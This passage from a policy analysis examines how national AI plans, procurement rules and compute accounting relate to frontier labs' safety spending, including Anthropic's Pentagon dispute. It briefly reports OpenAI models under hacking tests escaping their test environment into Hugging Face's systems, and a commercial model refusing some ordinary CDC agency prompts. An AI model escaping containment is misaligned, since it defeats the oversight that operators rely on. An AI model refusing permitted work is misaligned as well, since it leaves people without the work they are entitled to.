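The EU's approach is better suited to raising the safety budgets of labs that would otherwise do too little. It costs taxpayers little, and a lab can't avoid the duties by declining a grant. But a legal duty has to describe work that an inspector can check, which favours tests and reports over open-ended research. Britain's approach can support a project that may take years to produce a useful result, or may never produce one, but it has less influence over a lab that doesn't want to take part.

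Combining grants with regulation could work better than either alone. For example, grants can pay researchers to develop a test for deception, and a regulator can then require labs to run it. The public would pay for the early research, which no single lab had enough reason to fund, and the labs would pay the continuing cost of running the test.

### Few frontier labs to subsidise

Mistral is the EU's best-known developer of large models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain a stronger claim to a frontier lab, but the lab's American parent company controls its budget. The European Commission estimates that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

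European subsidies have little direct influence on the largest labs. The AI Factories are open to users in the EU and associated countries and give priority to start-ups and smaller firms. If using them required meeting a safety condition, OpenAI could decline and lose little. Access to European customers is much more valuable to it, so the AI Act can affect its spending even though the Action Plan's money can't.

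Public money could matter more for new labs. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), has chosen ten teams, two of them British, for a €125 million challenge to build labs that can compete with those in the United States and China. Each team can receive up to €26.5 million, but the budget would cover that amount for only four. Any team that reached the frontier would add a competitor to the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors increase the risk unless the newcomers put safety ahead of speed.

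A grant of €26.5 million would be trivial for OpenAI but could be most of a new lab's budget. If a government required such a lab to spend 10% of its grant on alignment research, the lab would probably comply, and it would then have a safety team before it had a powerful model.

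## What labs disclose about their safety spending

Governments publish at least part of their AI safety spending, but frontier labs publish much less, and the labs that do release figures each choose their own measure. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work had taken about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20. One week of data from one lab isn't enough to tell whether a government plan changed anything, but it gives a first idea of the size of the investment that a plan might crowd out or crowd in.

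### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by its own model, Claude, and how closely the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reason for including compute: it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chip use is logged, so it is easier to verify than how researchers spend their time.

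The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. The safety figure is also deliberately low. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic excluded work that improves both safety and capability, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's use for signs of danger. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, with six for pure safety work and ten for methods that make a model both more obedient and more useful. Its safety share is 6% by Anthropic's rule and 16% if the mixed work counts.

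Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, for the same week, and news accounts disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while 凤凰网 describes it as safety's share within that AI-driven research. The first reading is more likely, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed two possible rules, one reserving compute for safety and one limiting the compute available to AI research agents. The 6% and 12% figures would show where the company stood on each. If so, AI research agents used about twice as much compute as safety work did, though some of their work may itself have been on safety.

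A single week may not be representative of how a lab that trains large models divides its research computing. For example, a lab might use six units of computing for safety and 94 for other research. If a training run that used 40 of those 94 units ends and its chips sit idle, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though the safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

Measuring safety spending by compute also understates work that relies on people. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. If a hypothetical lab spent $900 million on research compute and $300 million on researchers' pay, with 6% of the compute and 15% of the pay going to safety, then safety would get $99 million, or about 8% of the combined budget. Anthropic has not published the equivalent share for staff, which matters because experienced researchers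 are among the resources most likely to be moved from safety to deployment when a lab is pushing to deploy.

### Compute in the share prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Gan reports that Anthropic describes its compute there as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety is not listed separately, so the chips for safety research must be included in those four uses.

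Gan used the prospectus's financial statements to work out how much of the compute spending could have served paying customers. The answer is at most 38% in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 62% and then 73% therefore went to other uses, which include free users as well as research. Gan sets these bounds beside outside estimates for the two largest American labs:

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
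|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

OpenAI's research share fell by about a third in a year, while the part of Anthropic's spending that did not serve paying customers grew. The figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable. But both companies work under the same American plan, so the contrast is still a reason for caution about attributing any one lab's figures to a national plan.

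The 73% also gives a rough range for safety's share of Anthropic's total compute. If the whole 73% were research and development, safety's 6% of it would be 4.4% of the total. If free users and internal tools used 20 percentage points of the 73, safety's share would be 3.2%. Gan's model of a lab's compute starts with 5% for safety and 50% for capability research, so safety gets about 9% of research compute, roughly 1.5 times the 6% Anthropic reports.

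*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 3.2% to 4.4% of that, safety would have received roughly $320 million to $440 million in those three months. This assumes that the July week was typical and that safety's share of spending matched its share of chips, and neither is certain. But even half the lower figure would be roughly ten times the budget of CAISI, the American testing body, which had about $15 million for the whole of 2026. Public testing on that scale can't replace much of what Anthropic spends on safety.

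The prospectus also indicates that Anthropic can pay for a larger safety team without any subsidy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading, finds that the company has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Its supply of chips is harder to expand at short notice. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 20 times its current annual rate of spending. Those commitments will give it more chips for every purpose, but it will need a great deal of revenue to meet them.

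Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives the directors legal protection when they spend money on safety that shareholders would rather keep, but it doesn't set how much they should spend. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, the prospectus may be a poor guide to the actual budget, because it is addressed to investors, and a company selling shares has every reason to present safety as ordinary good business.

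### Two different 20% figures at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total compute therefore depends on how much of its work is monitored. If the monitored work normally takes 10% of the company's compute, monitoring adds 2% to the total. If it takes half, monitoring adds 10%. Even if that share were known, OpenAI's figure couldn't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring falls under the broad definition of safety investment and Anthropic counted only research. The same lab's results on the two measures could differ widely.

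OpenAI also invested in safety by delaying training. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Such a delay loses a lab time against its rivals, which is the most valuable thing it can give up in the models of racing, but its accounts would show little more than idle or reassigned chips.

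Constantin traces these decisions to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. These events led to the largest recent change in a lab's safety spending with a known cause, and neither had much to do with a planning target. This is some of the better evidence that national plans matter little.

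In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI far more capable than people. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, its size stayed fixed while the company kept growing. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate from 100 units in 2023, it would have 2,700 three years later, and the promised 20 units would be 0.7% of the total.

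OpenAI didn't reach even the smaller amount, according to a May 2024 report in Fortune. Unnamed people familiar with the safety team told the magazine that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to 20%. OpenAI broke up the team that month, after both of its leaders had left. The lab's growing business seems to have crowded out safety work by taking compute promised to it. This happened more than a year before the American AI Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused it. Commercial pressure can therefore crowd out safety work without government help.

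### Counting papers and published tests

Outsiders can also count what labs publish. In January 2026 a researcher collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a Gemini model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated share of safety work fell steeply over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, although the margins of error for the three labs overlapped or nearly did.

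The decline at Anthropic, though surprising given the company's reputation, may be a poor guide to the work being done there, because the count did not cover a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. DeepMind's many papers on biology, weather and other sciences lower its safety share without taking resources from the people who work on language models. Short blog posts also counted the same as long papers.

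Secrecy further distorts counts of published research. Labs rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but many safety results are harmless to share. If a lab with 100 capability projects and ten safety projects publishes 5% of the first group and 80% of the second, the public sees five capability papers and eight safety papers. Safety then appears to be 62% of the lab's work when it is 9%. If the lab starts describing 20% of its capability projects to attract customers, the visible safety share falls to 29%, even though nobody has moved from safety to capability work. A national plan that encouraged labs to advertise their products could therefore appear to crowd out safety work.

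For Chinese labs, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted published safety tests. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings, which Reuters first reported:

| Releases | Number | Share |
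|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Published result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matched result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |

The nine releases in the last row are also among the 31.

These numbers show that a customer choosing a Chinese model usually has no published safety result to go on. Some of the 95% of models without one may still have been tested. Companies could have tested them privately, and China's rules require a security assessment, with the results sent to the regulator, before a company opens an influential AI service to the public. A company that releases a model in six sizes may also test the largest and publish nothing about the other five, each of which would count as a failure.

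The market incentive from Tsoy's model is weak here because a client firm can't pay extra for a safer AI system if it can't tell which one is safer. Publishing a test's results costs little compared with running the test, so a purchasing rule or subsidy that required publication could raise the 3.6% quickly. How much new testing would follow is harder to predict.

### Safety that costs performance

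Some safety measures take very little money or compute but make the model perform worse. For example, a lab might remove material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data to limit misuse, which could lower the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

The safety tax is then easy to measure, as ten points lost on one test. None of the measures discussed so far would capture it properly. Filtering data uses little compute, so it would barely change safety's share of compute, and it wouldn't add to a count of research papers. In a safety budget, it might appear as a few engineers' salaries.

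The benefit of filtering can also be limited. If the invented lab's previous model scored 30% on the test, the new one would have gained 60 points without the filtering. With it, the new model gained 50 and is still far better at hacking. If the lab then lets anyone download the model, the lab can't withdraw it or monitor most of its use. Removing the material before training is one of the few precautions that would still have an effect once the model is released.

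A national AI plan could make labs more or less willing to sacrifice a capability for safety. A government that ranks domestic models by test scores penalises a lab for each point it loses, while one that buys models for hospitals or offices doesn't need the missing skill. The Chinese plan promises a system for evaluating what models can do, so the choice of tests could affect safety even if officials don't see it as a safety decision.

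### More spending and lower risk

A lab that doubled its safety compute might not become any safer. Suppose a lab argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. An outside evaluator agrees, but mainly because the models are not yet capable of such harm. The evaluator gives less credit to the safeguards and alignment training that safety spending pays for.

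If the lab also reported a safety share of 6%, the two findings together wouldn't show that 6% was enough, though readers might think so. The evaluator's explanation implies that the risk could have been about as low with less spending, and that it could rise as the models improve even if the spending doesn't fall. In Jensen and colleagues' model of subsidised compute, too, labs can raise the share they devote to safety while their systems become more dangerous.

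A budget figure also can't show how well a safeguard works. If the lab's monitoring missed half of the dangerous actions it was meant to catch, outsiders couldn't learn that from the amount spent on it.

Even evaluators with access can publish only part of what they learn. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, faced this limit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. A government that wants to know whether its plan has affected safety work will face the same difficulty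 unless it can see the evidence itself or the labs agree on totals that reveal no secrets.

### Proposals for compute accounts

Several researchers have proposed such totals in order to slow AI development, or at least to check whether labs are slowing it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants labs to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

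1. The lab logs every job its chips run, including who started it, which chips and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
4. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects chosen at random. Larger projects are more likely to be picked.
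5. An auditor verifies the result.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through a channel where false reports are punished. They would start with the safety frameworks that a California law requires and later move to documents that carry stronger liability, such as financial statements.

The sorting is the hard part. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their invented example of a lab's accounts looks like this, with the second column, from the version that Larsen and Dean (2026) posted a day later, showing the lab after it moves compute away from capability research:

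| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that later helps train models | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, non-capability research is about 6% of all research compute, the same as Anthropic's estimate.

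A strict definition makes relabelling harder, because a lab can't count a reliability project as safety spending if the project also improves the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend the strictness for this reason in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. If experts still couldn't agree on what counts as narrow safety work, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exception for it and counting it as capability research too.

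These choices suit a rule meant to slow AI progress, but they are less suited to detecting crowding out, because much safety work uses few chips and a good deal of it also makes models more useful. A deployment drive might lead a lab to halve its team studying deception, which mostly reads transcripts, and double the compute for a method that makes models follow instructions. Accounts that followed the rules would then show almost no loss of safety work and a rise in capability research.

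Labs might also leave some compute out of their reports. According to Lifland, an auditor must verify both that the visible chips do what the lab says and that there are no hidden ones. If a lab reports 100 units of compute, with ten for safety, its reported safety share is 10%. If it also rents 50 unreported units elsewhere and uses them all for capability research, the true share is 6.7%.

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. That would be precise enough to confirm a cut in capability work from 66% of compute to 20%, including the customer use that helps train models. But if the error can reach six percentage points of a lab's compute, it would exceed the 4% that goes to non-capability research in the example. An auditor could then confirm that a lab had slowed down without knowing whether its safety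 research had grown or disappeared.

### Whether these figures could show the effect of a plan

At present, the labs' disclosures can't show whether national AI plans affect safety spending. Anthropic has published data for only one week, and detecting an effect requires data from at least before and after a plan. OpenAI has published a commitment it didn't keep and the cost of one system. The Chinese figures are counts of published papers, which reflect the labs' communication habits about as much as their research.

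If Anthropic repeats its estimate, researchers could at least compare the lab with itself over time, but its compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If the safety share fell from 6% to 3% over such a year, spending on safety compute would still double. Researchers could interpret that as either crowding out or growth, and they would not know what the lab would have spent without the plan.

The use of AI in research will also change what the share means. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Where AI agents take over safety research from people, safety compute rises and safety staff time may fall, whether or not policy changes. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow development. If a new government plan arrived in the same months as such an agreement, it would be almost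 impossible to separate their effects.

Regular audited reports would be slow to show whether a plan had changed a lab's safety share. Suppose the share in each fortnightly report typically differs from its average by about two percentage points, because training runs start and stop. If a plan lowered the average by one point, a researcher would need roughly 32 reports from before the plan and 32 from after it to be reasonably sure the drop was real. That is more than a year on each side, during which the lab would have released several models and multiplied its compute.

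If several labs reported by the same method, researchers could compare the share devoted to safety at labs more and less exposed to a national plan. But there are so few labs that an accident at one, such as the Hugging Face breach, could change the result more than the plan did. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic considers a common method and independent verification unsolved problems in comparing labs.

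Comparing SemiAnalysis's data from before and after China's five-year plan of March 2026 is not very informative, because only about six months of the period it reviewed fall after the plan. If 150 of the 857 releases came in those months, one or two would have had a matched safety result by launch at the overall rate. If the plan had doubled that rate, about three would have had one, but there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing three or more even if the rate had not changed. The larger group of 31 results would give a somewhat stronger test, although some of those results appeared after launch, and there has been less time for results on the newest models to appear.

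Comparisons between countries are even weaker, because Anthropic reports compute, while SemiAnalysis counted published tests in its review of Chinese releases. Applying SemiAnalysis's method to American releases would probably turn up more published results. American labs face disclosure rules in California and Europe, sell to large companies that ask for documentation, and don't have to work around chip controls. Any of these could explain such a difference, as could the Chinese practice of sending safety assessments to a regulator instead of publishing them.

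## Government purchasing rules and the labs that sell to governments

Governments fund, regulate and buy AI systems, and as buyers they can set terms. An agency can refuse to sign a contract until a lab has tested its model for dangerous abilities and shared the results. It can also buy on price and features alone, or demand that the lab drop existing precautions.

Suppose two labs bid for a contract that would cost either of them $80 million to fulfil, and one of them also spends $5 million on safety tests. If the agency takes the lowest price, the lab that runs the tests loses because its costs are $5 million higher. If the agency requires every supplier to run the tests, both labs pay for them and the careful one is at no disadvantage. This requirement increases safety investment only if the other lab wouldn't have run the tests anyway. If the agency instead demands that suppliers give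 up a precaution, the careful lab must either comply or lose the contract.

### What American agencies ask suppliers to show

The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and one on how they buy it (M-25-22). The memorandum on use sets extra rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The agency often needs information from the supplier to meet these requirements.

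The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added a political condition. In AGORA's copy of the text, the plan recommends that agencies contract only with developers whose frontier language models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". President Trump signed an order to that effect the same day, and the budget office published guidance (M-26-04) on the order in December 2025.

| Rule | What a supplier must provide or accept | Does it cover severe misuse or loss of control? |
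|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on use | Information for testing and monitoring high-impact systems | Only harm from the agency's own use |
| Memorandum on buying | Terms that make it easy to change supplier, and no training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent | No |
| July 2025 order | Truthful and politically neutral answers, and the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach | No |
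| December 2025 guidance | A policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a model card, advice for users and a way to report bad answers | Only if the lab's own documents cover it |

None of these rules requires a lab to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control. Model cards often describe such tests, but a lab can supply one without having run them. Most large American labs already publish similar documents, so the guidance probably requires little extra work from them.

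The neutrality rule could take some staff time from safety work. If two of a lab's ten test designers start measuring political slant, eight are left to study dangerous capabilities. But the order also calls for models that acknowledge uncertainty, and research on this can make models more honest in general.

The two memoranda exempt national security systems, so the Pentagon writes most of its own purchasing terms. It also has some of the strongest reasons to worry about severe risks.

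### The Pentagon contract and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, relying mostly on undisputed evidence.

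Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

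On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order was part of the department's AI strategy, so a government AI plan directly changed the terms offered to a frontier lab.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic endangers national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

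Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

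### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one of them, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, on March 26. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

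| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Danger the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |

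Lin found that the government's case relied entirely on a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company had no access to its models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

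According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

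Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law applied to deception and sabotage, not to a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Michael had insisted after the California ruling that the label remained in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case.

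Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

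The designations are narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from writing military software with it under a general licence. Contractors had good reason to be more cautious at first, because Hegseth's post barred them from any business with Anthropic and a Pentagon memorandum of March 5 applied the ban on its products to all defence contracts.

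### What rival labs accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work that month. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the wording it published also allows use for all lawful purposes.

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI says its agreement includes other protections: the company keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", runs its models in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier publicly supported Anthropic's position. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

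Anthropic and OpenAI relied on different kinds of protection. Anthropic's terms prohibited certain uses, but the company couldn't detect violations. OpenAI may be able to block a dangerous request on a system it runs itself, but it's unclear whether it would do so if the request were lawful. OpenAI's approach could also cost more, since someone has to build the safeguards and work with the military. A lab could therefore accept fewer limits on use and still spend more on safety in the broad sense.

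### Limits on use and safety research

Nothing in the California court's account suggests that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to do less safety research. Anthropic could have accepted the contract term and kept all its alignment researchers and dangerous-capability tests. The dispute is strong evidence that a government can penalise a lab for limiting how its models are used, but it isn't direct evidence that government purchasing crowds out safety investment.

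Purchasing rules could indirectly affect investment in safety research. Anthropic based its two limits partly on what it had learned from testing Claude. If a lab can't refuse a use after finding that its model is unreliable, the finding and the research behind it are worth less to the lab. It could still use the results to improve the model or warn the buyer.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect safety work. If training a model can count as manipulating it, a lab may worry that teaching the model to refuse certain requests will be seen as a supply chain risk. Refusals had already caused trouble in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it turned down some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A lab can avoid such problems by making a separate government model that refuses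 less, but it then has to train and test two versions.

Military customers can also limit monitoring. The version of Claude for national security users gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for these limits, but they prevent Anthropic from learning from misuse in some of the settings where misuse could do the most harm.

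In April 2026, while the government was defending the bans in court, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. A capable enough model may give a lab some room to keep its limits, though what Hegseth called Claude's "exquisite capabilities" hadn't prevented the designation.

### Political risk in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions as possible consequences. Of these, visa problems could affect safety research most directly if they kept experienced researchers out of the country.

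The prospectus also says that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks such events are. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, and about 94 of this document's roughly 300 pages cover risks. But these warnings include events that had already happened, so they are more than standard legal caution. Anthropic says it expects to continue its political advocacy. Another lab might instead keep its safety team but call its work quality control.

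### Purchasing in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union offers public buyers voluntary model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are better suited to software that ranks benefit claims than to a frontier model that might help someone make a weapon.

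Europe has less need to cover severe risks in its purchasing rules, because the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply whether or not a government buys them. A lab must test these models to sell them to anyone in the EU, so repeating the requirement in a government contract would add little work. The contract term could still help enforcement, since a ministry can withhold payment more quickly than a regulator can impose a fine.

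Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the American dispute could not take the same shape in Europe. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European lab in Anthropic's position would have to rely on other laws for protection.

British purchasing guidance is mostly about disclosure. PPN 017, a government note from February 2025, suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether they used AI to write a bid or will use it to provide a service. The answers don't affect the supplier's score, so safer AI doesn't help a supplier win the contract. The government's AI Playbook, published the same month, gives officials general advice on security, human control and buying. Neither document requires suppliers to have their AI tested by the AI Security Institute before selling to the government.

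China requires registration only for AI services offered to the public, so the requirement doesn't automatically cover a model that a ministry buys for its own staff. But a state buyer can require a registration certificate in its tender or award points for one. Labs that already serve the Chinese public would have a certificate, so such a requirement would mainly exclude foreign and unregistered suppliers. It would lead to new safety work only at a lab that registered in order to bid, and most of that work would be on the content tests that registration involves.

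In guidelines issued in October 2025, China's internet regulator and state planning agency advised government offices using large models to guard against false answers and to keep state secrets out of unclassified models. Following this advice could raise spending on reliability and security, which count as safety investment under the broad definition, but the advice gives labs little reason to study deception or loss of control.

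### Conditions on grants

Governments can also set terms through grants, but American agencies rarely used grants to govern AI before 2025. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices of federal funding opportunities from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning", checked the matches by hand, and found 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes had criteria or restrictions specific to AI.

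The federal housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and some local officials then used them with facial recognition to watch tenants, which the grant's rules didn't forbid. After the press reported this, the department banned automated surveillance in future grants.

The count of nine may be slightly low, because a notice could restrict a technology without using any of the search terms. It also mainly concerns the universities, charities and local governments that receive grants. Few frontier labs receive them, though their customers may. If a grant required a hospital to use a tested model, labs would have a commercial reason to test theirs.

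The 2025 memorandum on using AI does not cover grants, and neither did its predecessor under President Biden. Bateyko and Levy found one sign of change in January 2025, when the research arm of the Justice Department asked applicants to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI in their projects. Since then, Washington has mostly used AI conditions on grants to discourage regulation. A presidential order of December 2025 directs agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with AI laws the administration opposes. In another field, the Biden administration did use grants for safety. Its biosecurity policy, which came from the same order as its AI rules, applied risk controls to federally funded research.

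### How much government sales are worth to a lab

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. When the dispute began, the company reportedly expected revenue of at least $18 billion in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

| Annual amount | Share of $18 billion | Share of $67 billion |
|---|---|---|
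| Pentagon agreement at its maximum, $100 million | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Five agreements of that size, $500 million | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Threatened loss of "multiple billions", taken as $3 billion | 17% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's total direct federal sales are unknown, so the middle row is a guess at what they could be. OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million limit in 2025, so the share is probably small for them too. Civilian agencies paid even less at first. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which makes sense only as a way to win users and influence.

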